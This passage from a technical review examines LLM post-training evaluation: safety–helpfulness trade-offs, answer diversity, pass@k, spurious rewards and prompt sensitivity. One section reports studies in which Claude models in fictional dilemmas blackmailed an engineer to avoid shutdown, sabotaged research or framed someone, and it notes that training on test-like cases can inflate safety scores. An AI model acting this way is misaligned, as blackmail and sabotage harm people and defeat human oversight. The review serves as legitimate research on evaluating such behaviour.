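The trade-off between safety and helpfulness also persisted. Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness ($R^2$ = 0.77), and a model trained on the average of the two scores fell on the same line. Yet the two goals are compatible on these tasks. GPT-5.1, without any of this training, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with Qwen as the evaluator, and its attempts were among the training examples.

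In those examples, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated ($R^2=0.01$). But the examples came from many models, whereas the covariance argument concerns the behaviour of a single model. A model that mostly either acts at once or holds back can become safer by holding back more often, which makes it less helpful. A shortage of data is another possible explanation, because far fewer pairs of examples were suitable for training on both goals together.

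### Training on the test and training on reasons

Safety training can also improve a safety score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Anthropic saw this in tests that put its Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

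SFT on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The next set of answers was generated with an added instruction to take ethics and transparency seriously, which was removed before training. The AI behaved well in every example in both sets, but in the second it also tended to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

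In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI has no opportunity to misbehave itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the result.

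Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, showed a similar gap. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. A test score is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere once developers train on cases that resemble the test.

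Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easier test than Plaut's because that training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

These results come from one company's audits of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work, which makes it hard to predict how they will work in new settings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason Anthropic studies what happens inside its models is to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

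### The same training on different models

The side effects of an update can also reverse depending on the base model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three raw base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. They used SFT alone or followed it with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order.

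On the topics covered in training, the models favoured the majority group more strongly than the data did. The effect was weakest when GRPO was the last training stage. It was also weaker when the models reasoned before answering, so this measure of a model's values also depends on the evaluation settings.

Models with similar scores for political balance could also differ in how firmly they held their positions. Liu and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that favoured neither party overall after two rounds of training. They told these models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the party they agreed with slightly less. Models that had also been neutral after the first round switched 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had favoured one party after the first round switched only 5% to 7%.

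The base models differed most clearly on tests unrelated to the survey. The table gives percentages before training and the range across the five training routes, with each route averaged over the eleven mixtures of opinions. These models answered the survey questions without writing out any reasoning.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
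| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 12.3–13.6 | 49.7 | 39.8–42.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.2 | 25.3–27.8 | 83.0 | 83.4–84.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 | 12.0–14.3 | 68.8 | 65.5–66.8 |

Instruction following improved by 3 to 5 points in Llama and fell by 8 to 11 points in Qwen3. With IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error of Qwen3's starting score is about 2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. Llama's gain is less certain, and OLMo's gain is smaller still. The mixture of opinions had no consistent effect on these scores.

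Qwen3 had more room to fall on IFEval because the other two models started near the bottom of the scale. But it also had the highest score on GSM8K (grade-school maths) and kept it, while Llama lost 7 to 10 points. A developer who tried this training only on Qwen3 would conclude that it harms instruction following but not maths, while one who tried it only on Llama would conclude the opposite.

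## Training experiments: how varied the answers remain

The four preference-tuning methods that Janiak and colleagues compared barely changed output diversity, but all four started from a model that had already gone through SFT, so the comparison would not have shown any variety lost in that earlier round. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after every round, using 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters each. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values.

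One version is the raw base model. Three "Think" versions, which write out their reasoning, come from successive rounds of SFT, DPO and RL. Their SFT examples came from two teacher models. Three "Instruct" versions, which answer directly, went through the same kinds of rounds with data from a wider range of sources. Six "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to RL.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers, on four measures:

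- Embedding distance, described earlier, responds mainly to differences in meaning.
- The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers, uses the same embeddings, so it isn't independent evidence.
- Word variety counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all 16 answers and divides by the number expected from random text of the same length.
- Logical diversity relies on a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if on balance they contradict each other.

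### Which rounds reduce variety

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the raw base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because Instruct SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT. That model had 38% of the original diversity, and Instruct SFT raised this to 62%, an increase of more than half. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data, which is plausible, but the Instruct data also left out written reasoning, among other differences, and no experiment changed only the number of teachers.

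The RL-Zero models kept most of the variety in their answers partly because training changed them less. On GSM8K, they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly on one try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning, and concluded that this never restores diversity. Their results support this on most tasks, but not on summarization. On Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the raw base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. An LLM judge preferred 38% of the Reddit summaries to a reference summary when the models reasoned first, and 13% when they didn't.

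### Varied words, similar meanings

Story writing shows the sharpest conflict between quality and variety. An LLM judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the raw base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept all of their variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The win rate doesn't measure this loss of variety, because the judge compares two stories at a time without seeing how similar each is to the same model's other 15.

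Word variety rose instead, from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think model. "The keeper lit the lamp alone" and "A solitary guardian kindled his lantern" have 11 distinct words out of 12 but describe the same scene. The measure also pools all the answers, so repetition within one answer lowers it. "Rain rain rain rain" and "Snow snow snow snow" have only two distinct words out of eight, though they differ in meaning. Post-training may therefore have raised word variety partly by making each story less repetitive, and that part of the increase would be weak evidence that the stories differ more from each other.

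Logical diversity barely fell, from 1.16 to 1.12 for Think and to 1.02 for Instruct. The stories became more alike overall, but their events still contradicted each other.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Diversity also falls when a model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which is harmless. To separate this effect from a real narrowing of answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance again among correct answers only. If that distance falls nearly as much as the distance among all answers, most of the lost diversity is real narrowing, but if it hardly falls, training has mainly removed errors.

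The first column below gives the share of the loss in variety that they attribute to real narrowing. The second gives the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers, calculated from their averages for the final Instruct model.

| Task | Share reported | Share for Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% | 91% |
| Three maths tests | 57–64% | 60–70% |
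| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | 10% |

The columns disagree clearly only on MBPP. The reported 38% may be the share that came from removing errors, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%. A comparison of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. The average difference between correct programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. The HumanEval figure is uncertain for a different reason: the raw base model solved only 14% of those problems in 16 tries, so its correct answers come from at most 23 of the 164 problems.

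### When less variety is an improvement

Someone who asks a math question wants the right answer every time. The final Think model's 16 answers to a GSM8K question were nearly the same, so taking a majority vote added only 0.4 points to its accuracy. Voting added 24 points for the raw base model, but its accuracy still reached only 80%, compared with 93% for a single answer from Think. Consistency is also useful when a model refuses a dangerous request or fills in a form.

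Variety is more useful when the model is less reliable. On an algebra test, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model each answered about 49% of questions correctly on one try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. But voting slightly lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

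A second answer is useful in itself when someone wants story ideas or an overview of a contested question. The Think model's embedding distance fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of value-laden conversations. This measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

### Pass@k as a test of useful variety

Extra attempts help only if some succeed where others fail, so pass@k is a practical test of variety on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a test has two problems, a base model solves the first 60% of the time and the second 5%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 1%.

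| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 58% | 78% |
| After training | 48% | 52% | 57% |

Training helps a user who reads only one answer but hurts a user who can check 16, because the trained model almost always fails the second problem.

The ranking of two Olmo models also reverses between pass@1 and pass@16. On HumanEval, Think leads Instruct on pass@1, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but trails it on pass@16, by 95.7% to 98.2%. Instruct's lead on pass@16 is only about four problems. Embedding distance would not have predicted it, since Think's programs were slightly more varied by that measure.

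Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings across many RLVR-trained models. In the maths experiments, they gave the base model and the trained model the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models led for small $k$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

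With that many attempts, a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to GSM8K questions it had answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result on that test.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation can teach it new ones. The crossings alone don't prove this, because a model that gives every possible answer some tiny probability will solve everything given enough attempts. A lead at large $k$ may therefore partly reflect probability spread thinly over many answers. The findings also cover only the RLVR methods of early 2025. Whatever its cause, the crossing still matters to a user who can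 check a hundred answers.

### Why another study found no collapse

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared four trained models with their baselines and found no consistent loss of diversity. The table averages the changes it reports on three competition maths tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
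|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | RL | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | RL | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| s1.1-7B | SFT | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

None of the models fell clearly below its baseline, so there was no collapse in the sense of a large drop in pass@k. But the two RL models that improved on pass@1 had almost no advantage left at ten attempts, as one would expect just before the crossings that Yue and colleagues found at larger $k$. The SFT model had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and its lead grew with more attempts, which fits their claim about distillation. The tests have only 30 or 40 problems each, so the smaller changes are probably noise. Gaps also tend to shrink when both models approach 100%.

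### Keeping the accuracy and more of the variety

Accuracy can improve without the full loss of variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs both the base model and the RL model at every token. Where their most likely tokens differ, the hybrid uses the RL model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

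| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The RL model's lead disappeared at 256 attempts, although the base model did not clearly overtake it. The hybrid kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and beat the RL model at 256 attempts by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the interval for that difference just includes zero. Choosing either the base or the RL model to write each whole answer, in a ratio that matched the hybrid's pass@1, reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts.

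The RL model began its answers similarly. Across 16 answers to a problem, it averaged 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. Making the base model start with the RL model's usual first word, "Alright", recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. Most of the rest came from choices later in the answer. Using simple rules to insert words such as "Wait" made the base model worse.

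The hybrid is more useful for diagnosis than for generating answers efficiently, because it runs two models at once. But it shows that much of what this model learned from RL could be separated from its tendency to answer in the same way.

### Why reward training can narrow answers

The idealised training formula given earlier shows where some of this narrowing comes from. For two answers $a$ and $b$, it implies

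$$\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,e^{t\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A correct proof that the base model gives a hundred times less often than another remains a hundred times rarer. If the rewards differ, even a small gap can change the ratio greatly, as in the earlier example of labellers with a small bias towards agreement. When the KL penalty is weak, almost all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward, and mostly to those among them that the base model already favoured.

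The usual penalty, reverse KL, is large when the trained model gives answers that the base model rarely gives. Forward KL is large when the trained model drops answers that the base model gives. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that forward KL does not reliably protect variety better, even though its definition suggests it would. In common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, both penalties tend to make a concentrated distribution the optimum, so even training that works perfectly would produce a narrow range of answers.

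*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward less varied answers to maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. The objective doesn't favor variety, because a model that always gives one correct answer receives the same average reward as one that alternates among ten. Sampling probably adds to the problem, because GRPO doesn't directly reinforce a rare correct answer that never appears among its samples.

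Both papers propose changing the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues define a target distribution that covers several kinds of good answer. The other paper divides each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so a rare correct answer gets a larger reward. This makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its original reward, so ten equally good answers would each have a probability of one tenth.

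The theory covers only part of what happened to Olmo 3. Variety fell most during SFT, which uses no reward. It rose slightly during the Think line's RL round, which had no KL penalty.

### Too little variety, or too much

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that SFT has no built-in bias towards narrow answers either. The paper takes the chance that two independent model answers to the same prompt match, and divides it by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. For example, if 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, two people agree 58% of the time. If a model says yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.56.

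They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Fine-tuning on people's answers brought all four within 10% of the human level on every survey after about 3,000 examples. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One model's ratio started close to that level but rose to 2.22 on a US survey before recovering.

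Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of the models' programs with that of people's accepted solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level, so by this standard the Qwen models improved by becoming less varied.

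They also prove that the gap between the model's chance of a match and the target's can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where $p$ is the distribution of the training answers and $q$ is the model's. A model that closely imitates its examples must therefore be about as varied as they are. This is reassuring if the examples come from thousands of people, but much less so if they come from two teacher models. The right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right answers, since a model that said yes 30% of the time in the example above would have a perfect ratio of 1.

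### Answering from another perspective

A narrow default can be deliberate, and it does little harm if users can override it. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. Sampling many answers to a neutral prompt doesn't test whether the model can still adapt in this way.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this ability, which they call steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each of two answers expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They trained with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama 3.1.

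Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question when the prompt specified no perspective. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite side. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made steerability worse. When the models answered in their own words, steerability lasted longer but still declined.

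Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most cases, the models could no longer tell which answer expressed the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models on that recognition task alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of this recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the losses may be smaller with the mixtures of goals developers normally use.

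## Repeat evaluations with a different base model or prompt

Many of the training experiments above started from Qwen2.5 models, including all four of MathIF's base models. Their results may not carry over to other model families, because the same training can sharply raise one base model's maths scores and do nothing for another's. A prompt that suits the trained model better than the base model makes the training look more effective than it was.

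### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with much worse ones. One was assigned by coin toss. Another went only to answers that matched a wrong answer, the one the model had given most often before training. A third went to any answer, right or wrong, that put something in the box where the prompt asks for the final result.

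The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers added 24.1, the coin toss added 21.4 and the box reward added 13.8. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved clearly when rewarded for wrong answers. But OLMo 2 7B stayed roughly flat unless it was rewarded for correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with informative rewards. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen models could therefore credit it with a gain that a coin toss would also have produced.

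Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to the Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of writing Python code in their solutions. The models can't run the code, so they have to predict its output. The table gives percentages on MATH-500 before any training. The last column is the change in score, in points, when the model had to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Base model | Score | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Change when made to use Python |
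|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65 | 61 | 28 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 54 | 53 | 17 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92 | 40 | 62 | −19.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 21.4 | 98 | 21 | 40 | −2.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0 | 0 | – | 9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 37 | −21.6 |

(The paper also prints 35% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without Python, but only 28% fits the overall score.)

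The last column is better evidence than the higher accuracy with Python, which could mean only that the two Qwen2.5-Math models use Python on easier questions. In the last column, the models could not choose when to use Python, and their scores still rose. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing Python from 65% to 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from plain words to Python.

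Python can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that many wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

### How a coin toss can change a model

Under the idealised training formula, a coin-toss reward should change nothing on average, because it has zero covariance with every property of an answer. Shao and colleagues propose that the effect comes from clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move in one round of updates. Their runs set the limit at 20% in either direction. Once a probability is past the limit, rewards that would push it further have no effect, but rewards that would bring it back still do.

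The limit affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, so random rewards soon start pushing it back down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. The token can reach only the lower limit, at 0.68, where the net push is upwards. Over many updates, this should strengthen the model's existing behaviors, which raises the score if those behaviors are associated with correct answers.

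Without clipping, coin-toss rewards gave no reliable gain, although single runs sometimes improved or got worse by chance. In a technical note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, choosing between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that the starting model already favoured, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not. Shao and colleagues give clipping as their explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper, having left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version.

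### Test questions seen in pretraining

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a set of questions released after the model, it reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly.

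This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains from bad rewards. To test that explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly made the model worse. But the new problems were long sums with awkward fractions, so they differed from MATH-500 questions in type as well as novelty. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these sums, even if the model had memorised nothing.

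AIME offers a closer comparison, because the 2024 and 2025 exams contain the same kind of question and only the 2025 exam is newer than the models. On AIME 2024, coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. On AIME 2025, the rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, but each exam has only 30 questions, and the 2025 questions may also be harder for the model.

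*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. That would explain why a model that had seen the questions didn't score higher before training with those rewards.

Later experiments found gains that are harder to attribute to memorisation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even where contamination isn't an issue. They agree that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but find that this alone doesn't improve them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised one OLMo 2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Since there was no problem to remember or solve, training probably reinforced a useful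 way of responding to the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, so this kind of improvement isn't limited to Qwen.

The same paper trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. This experiment isolates the effect of the starting model better than a comparison between model families, because in ordinary RL each model also generates its own training answers.

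According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, the cause remains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A developer can guard against being misled without knowing the cause. Shao and colleagues recommend testing a new reward on several model families and against a random reward. PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can post-train small models. According to Epoch AI, its score is an average over four base models and seven benchmarks, so that no single base model determines the result.

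### How a low starting score inflates a gain

All these gains depend on the starting score, which can be wrong. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in seven widely shared RL papers with the developers' official figures or with standardised re-tests, such as the one by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores than these sources. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation. The likely causes included unsuitable prompts, programs that misread the answers, poor temperature settings and tight length limits.

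Let $w$ be the prompt used in a paper and $w^*$ a prompt that suits the base model better. The reported gain then has two parts:

$$S_{\text{after}}(w)-S_{\text{before}}(w)=\big[S_{\text{after}}(w)-S_{\text{before}}(w^*)\big]+\big[S_{\text{before}}(w^*)-S_{\text{before}}(w)\big]$$

Anyone can get the second part by changing the prompt, without any training. Shao and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate both parts. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts. It scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, which they used for their main results, and 63.2% with an ordinary instruction from another project, SimpleRL-Zoo. Its best score, 68.8%, came with a paragraph of meaningless text before the question. The table compares the trained models' scores with each of these starting points.

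| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 63.2 | Gain over 68.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| Majority answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Coin toss | 70.8 | 21.4 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Anything in the box | 63.2 | 13.8 | 0.0 | −5.6 |

Changing the prompt to filler text could account for 19.4 of the 21.4 points that the coin toss seemed to add. The remaining 2 points are within noise, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Correct rewards still have a clear advantage over every starting point. The box reward's whole gain disappears with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt.

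The last column is somewhat biased against training, because it gives the untrained model the best of five prompts, chosen after seeing the test scores, without doing the same for the trained model. Chandak and colleagues had the same problem, since they compared published scores and didn't re-test the trained models. Their findings therefore show that the size of the gains is unknown, not that there were none. They ask researchers to release trained models and individual answers so that others can check the results.

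Shao and colleagues trained and tested the model with each prompt in turn. Three of the prompts, including the default and the SimpleRL-Zoo one, led to similar scores after training, so the gain was largest where the starting score was lowest. Answers that the marking program couldn't read explain only part of the low starting score. The program could read 78.9% of answers with the default prompt and 84.1% with filler text, a difference of about 5 points, while accuracy differed by 19 points.

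### Chat templates and base models

The chat template can lower scores even more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math models with different templates before any RL. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which the assistant first reasons between tags and then answers. The second column below gives the 7B model's MATH-500 score, and the third gives the 1.5B model's average over five maths tests, both in percent. Given suitable training questions, RL then raised the 1.5B model's average to roughly 40% with each of the three templates, and the last column gives the implied gain.

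| Prompt | 7B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, five tests | Implied gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 7.9 | about 32 points |
| Qwen's template | 50.6 | 24.2 | about 16 points |
| Question only | 69.0 | 33.1 | about 7 points |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | 19.7 | not trained |

The same base model seems to gain about four and a half times as much from RL with one template as with no template, although its final score is about the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys some of the model's ability and RL then rebuilds it. They suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question with no template the most familiar prompt.

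Using bare questions for every model wouldn't be fair either, because the Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer a question, instead of continuing it, when they had the R1 template. Pretraining still affects the results even with a good prompt. RL barely improved Llama 3.2 3B at first, but it helped much more after Liu and colleagues pretrained the model further on maths text.

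Post-training can also make a model less sensitive to the template. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 20 to 28 points, depending on the model and decoding settings. The scores of the instruction-tuned versions barely changed. If an evaluator uses this template for both versions, the difference in scores reflects both better maths and greater familiarity with the template. Reporting scores with and without the template would separate the two.

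### Giving every model the same preparation

Comparisons between released models also depend on how each model was prepared. Some developers train on material that resembles a benchmark's questions, which can make one model family look better than another even if the material doesn't include the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, and they correct for it by fine-tuning every model on the same relevant examples before testing it.

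Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on that benchmark's training questions, then tested the version of each model that scored best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and $\tau$ for the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The first principal component accounted for 86% of the variance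 after the extra training, so part of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from uneven preparation rather than lasting differences in ability.

The method was tested only on models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks, and it needed at least 1,000 training examples for each benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training examples with reinforcement learning at test time. This change also made rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, much more consistent.

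This kind of ranking helps someone choose a model to fine-tune, but it is a poor way to judge an update because the extra training can erase the update's effects. On one question-answering benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base version of Gemma 2 9B first and the instruction-tuned version 17th when they tested the models as released. After both had the same extra training, they ranked first and second. For someone who uses the instruction-tuned model as released, the 17th-place result is the relevant one. The benchmarks also don't measure output diversity, over-refusal or how well answers suit users.

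### How much of prompt sensitivity comes from the marking

In 2023, Sclar and others reported that changes in prompt formatting could alter scores and rankings. Later studies agreed, and in one case labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. *POSIX* (2024) pointed out that developers' announcements of new models still often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

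Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this instability comes from the marking. They gave seven instruction-tuned models 12 versions of each prompt, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. They marked the results first with the usual automatic methods and then with an LLM judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response. With the automatic method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 prompts.)

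The next table shows how well the rankings from different prompts agreed, measured by average rank correlation. Each row uses the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Automatic marking | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

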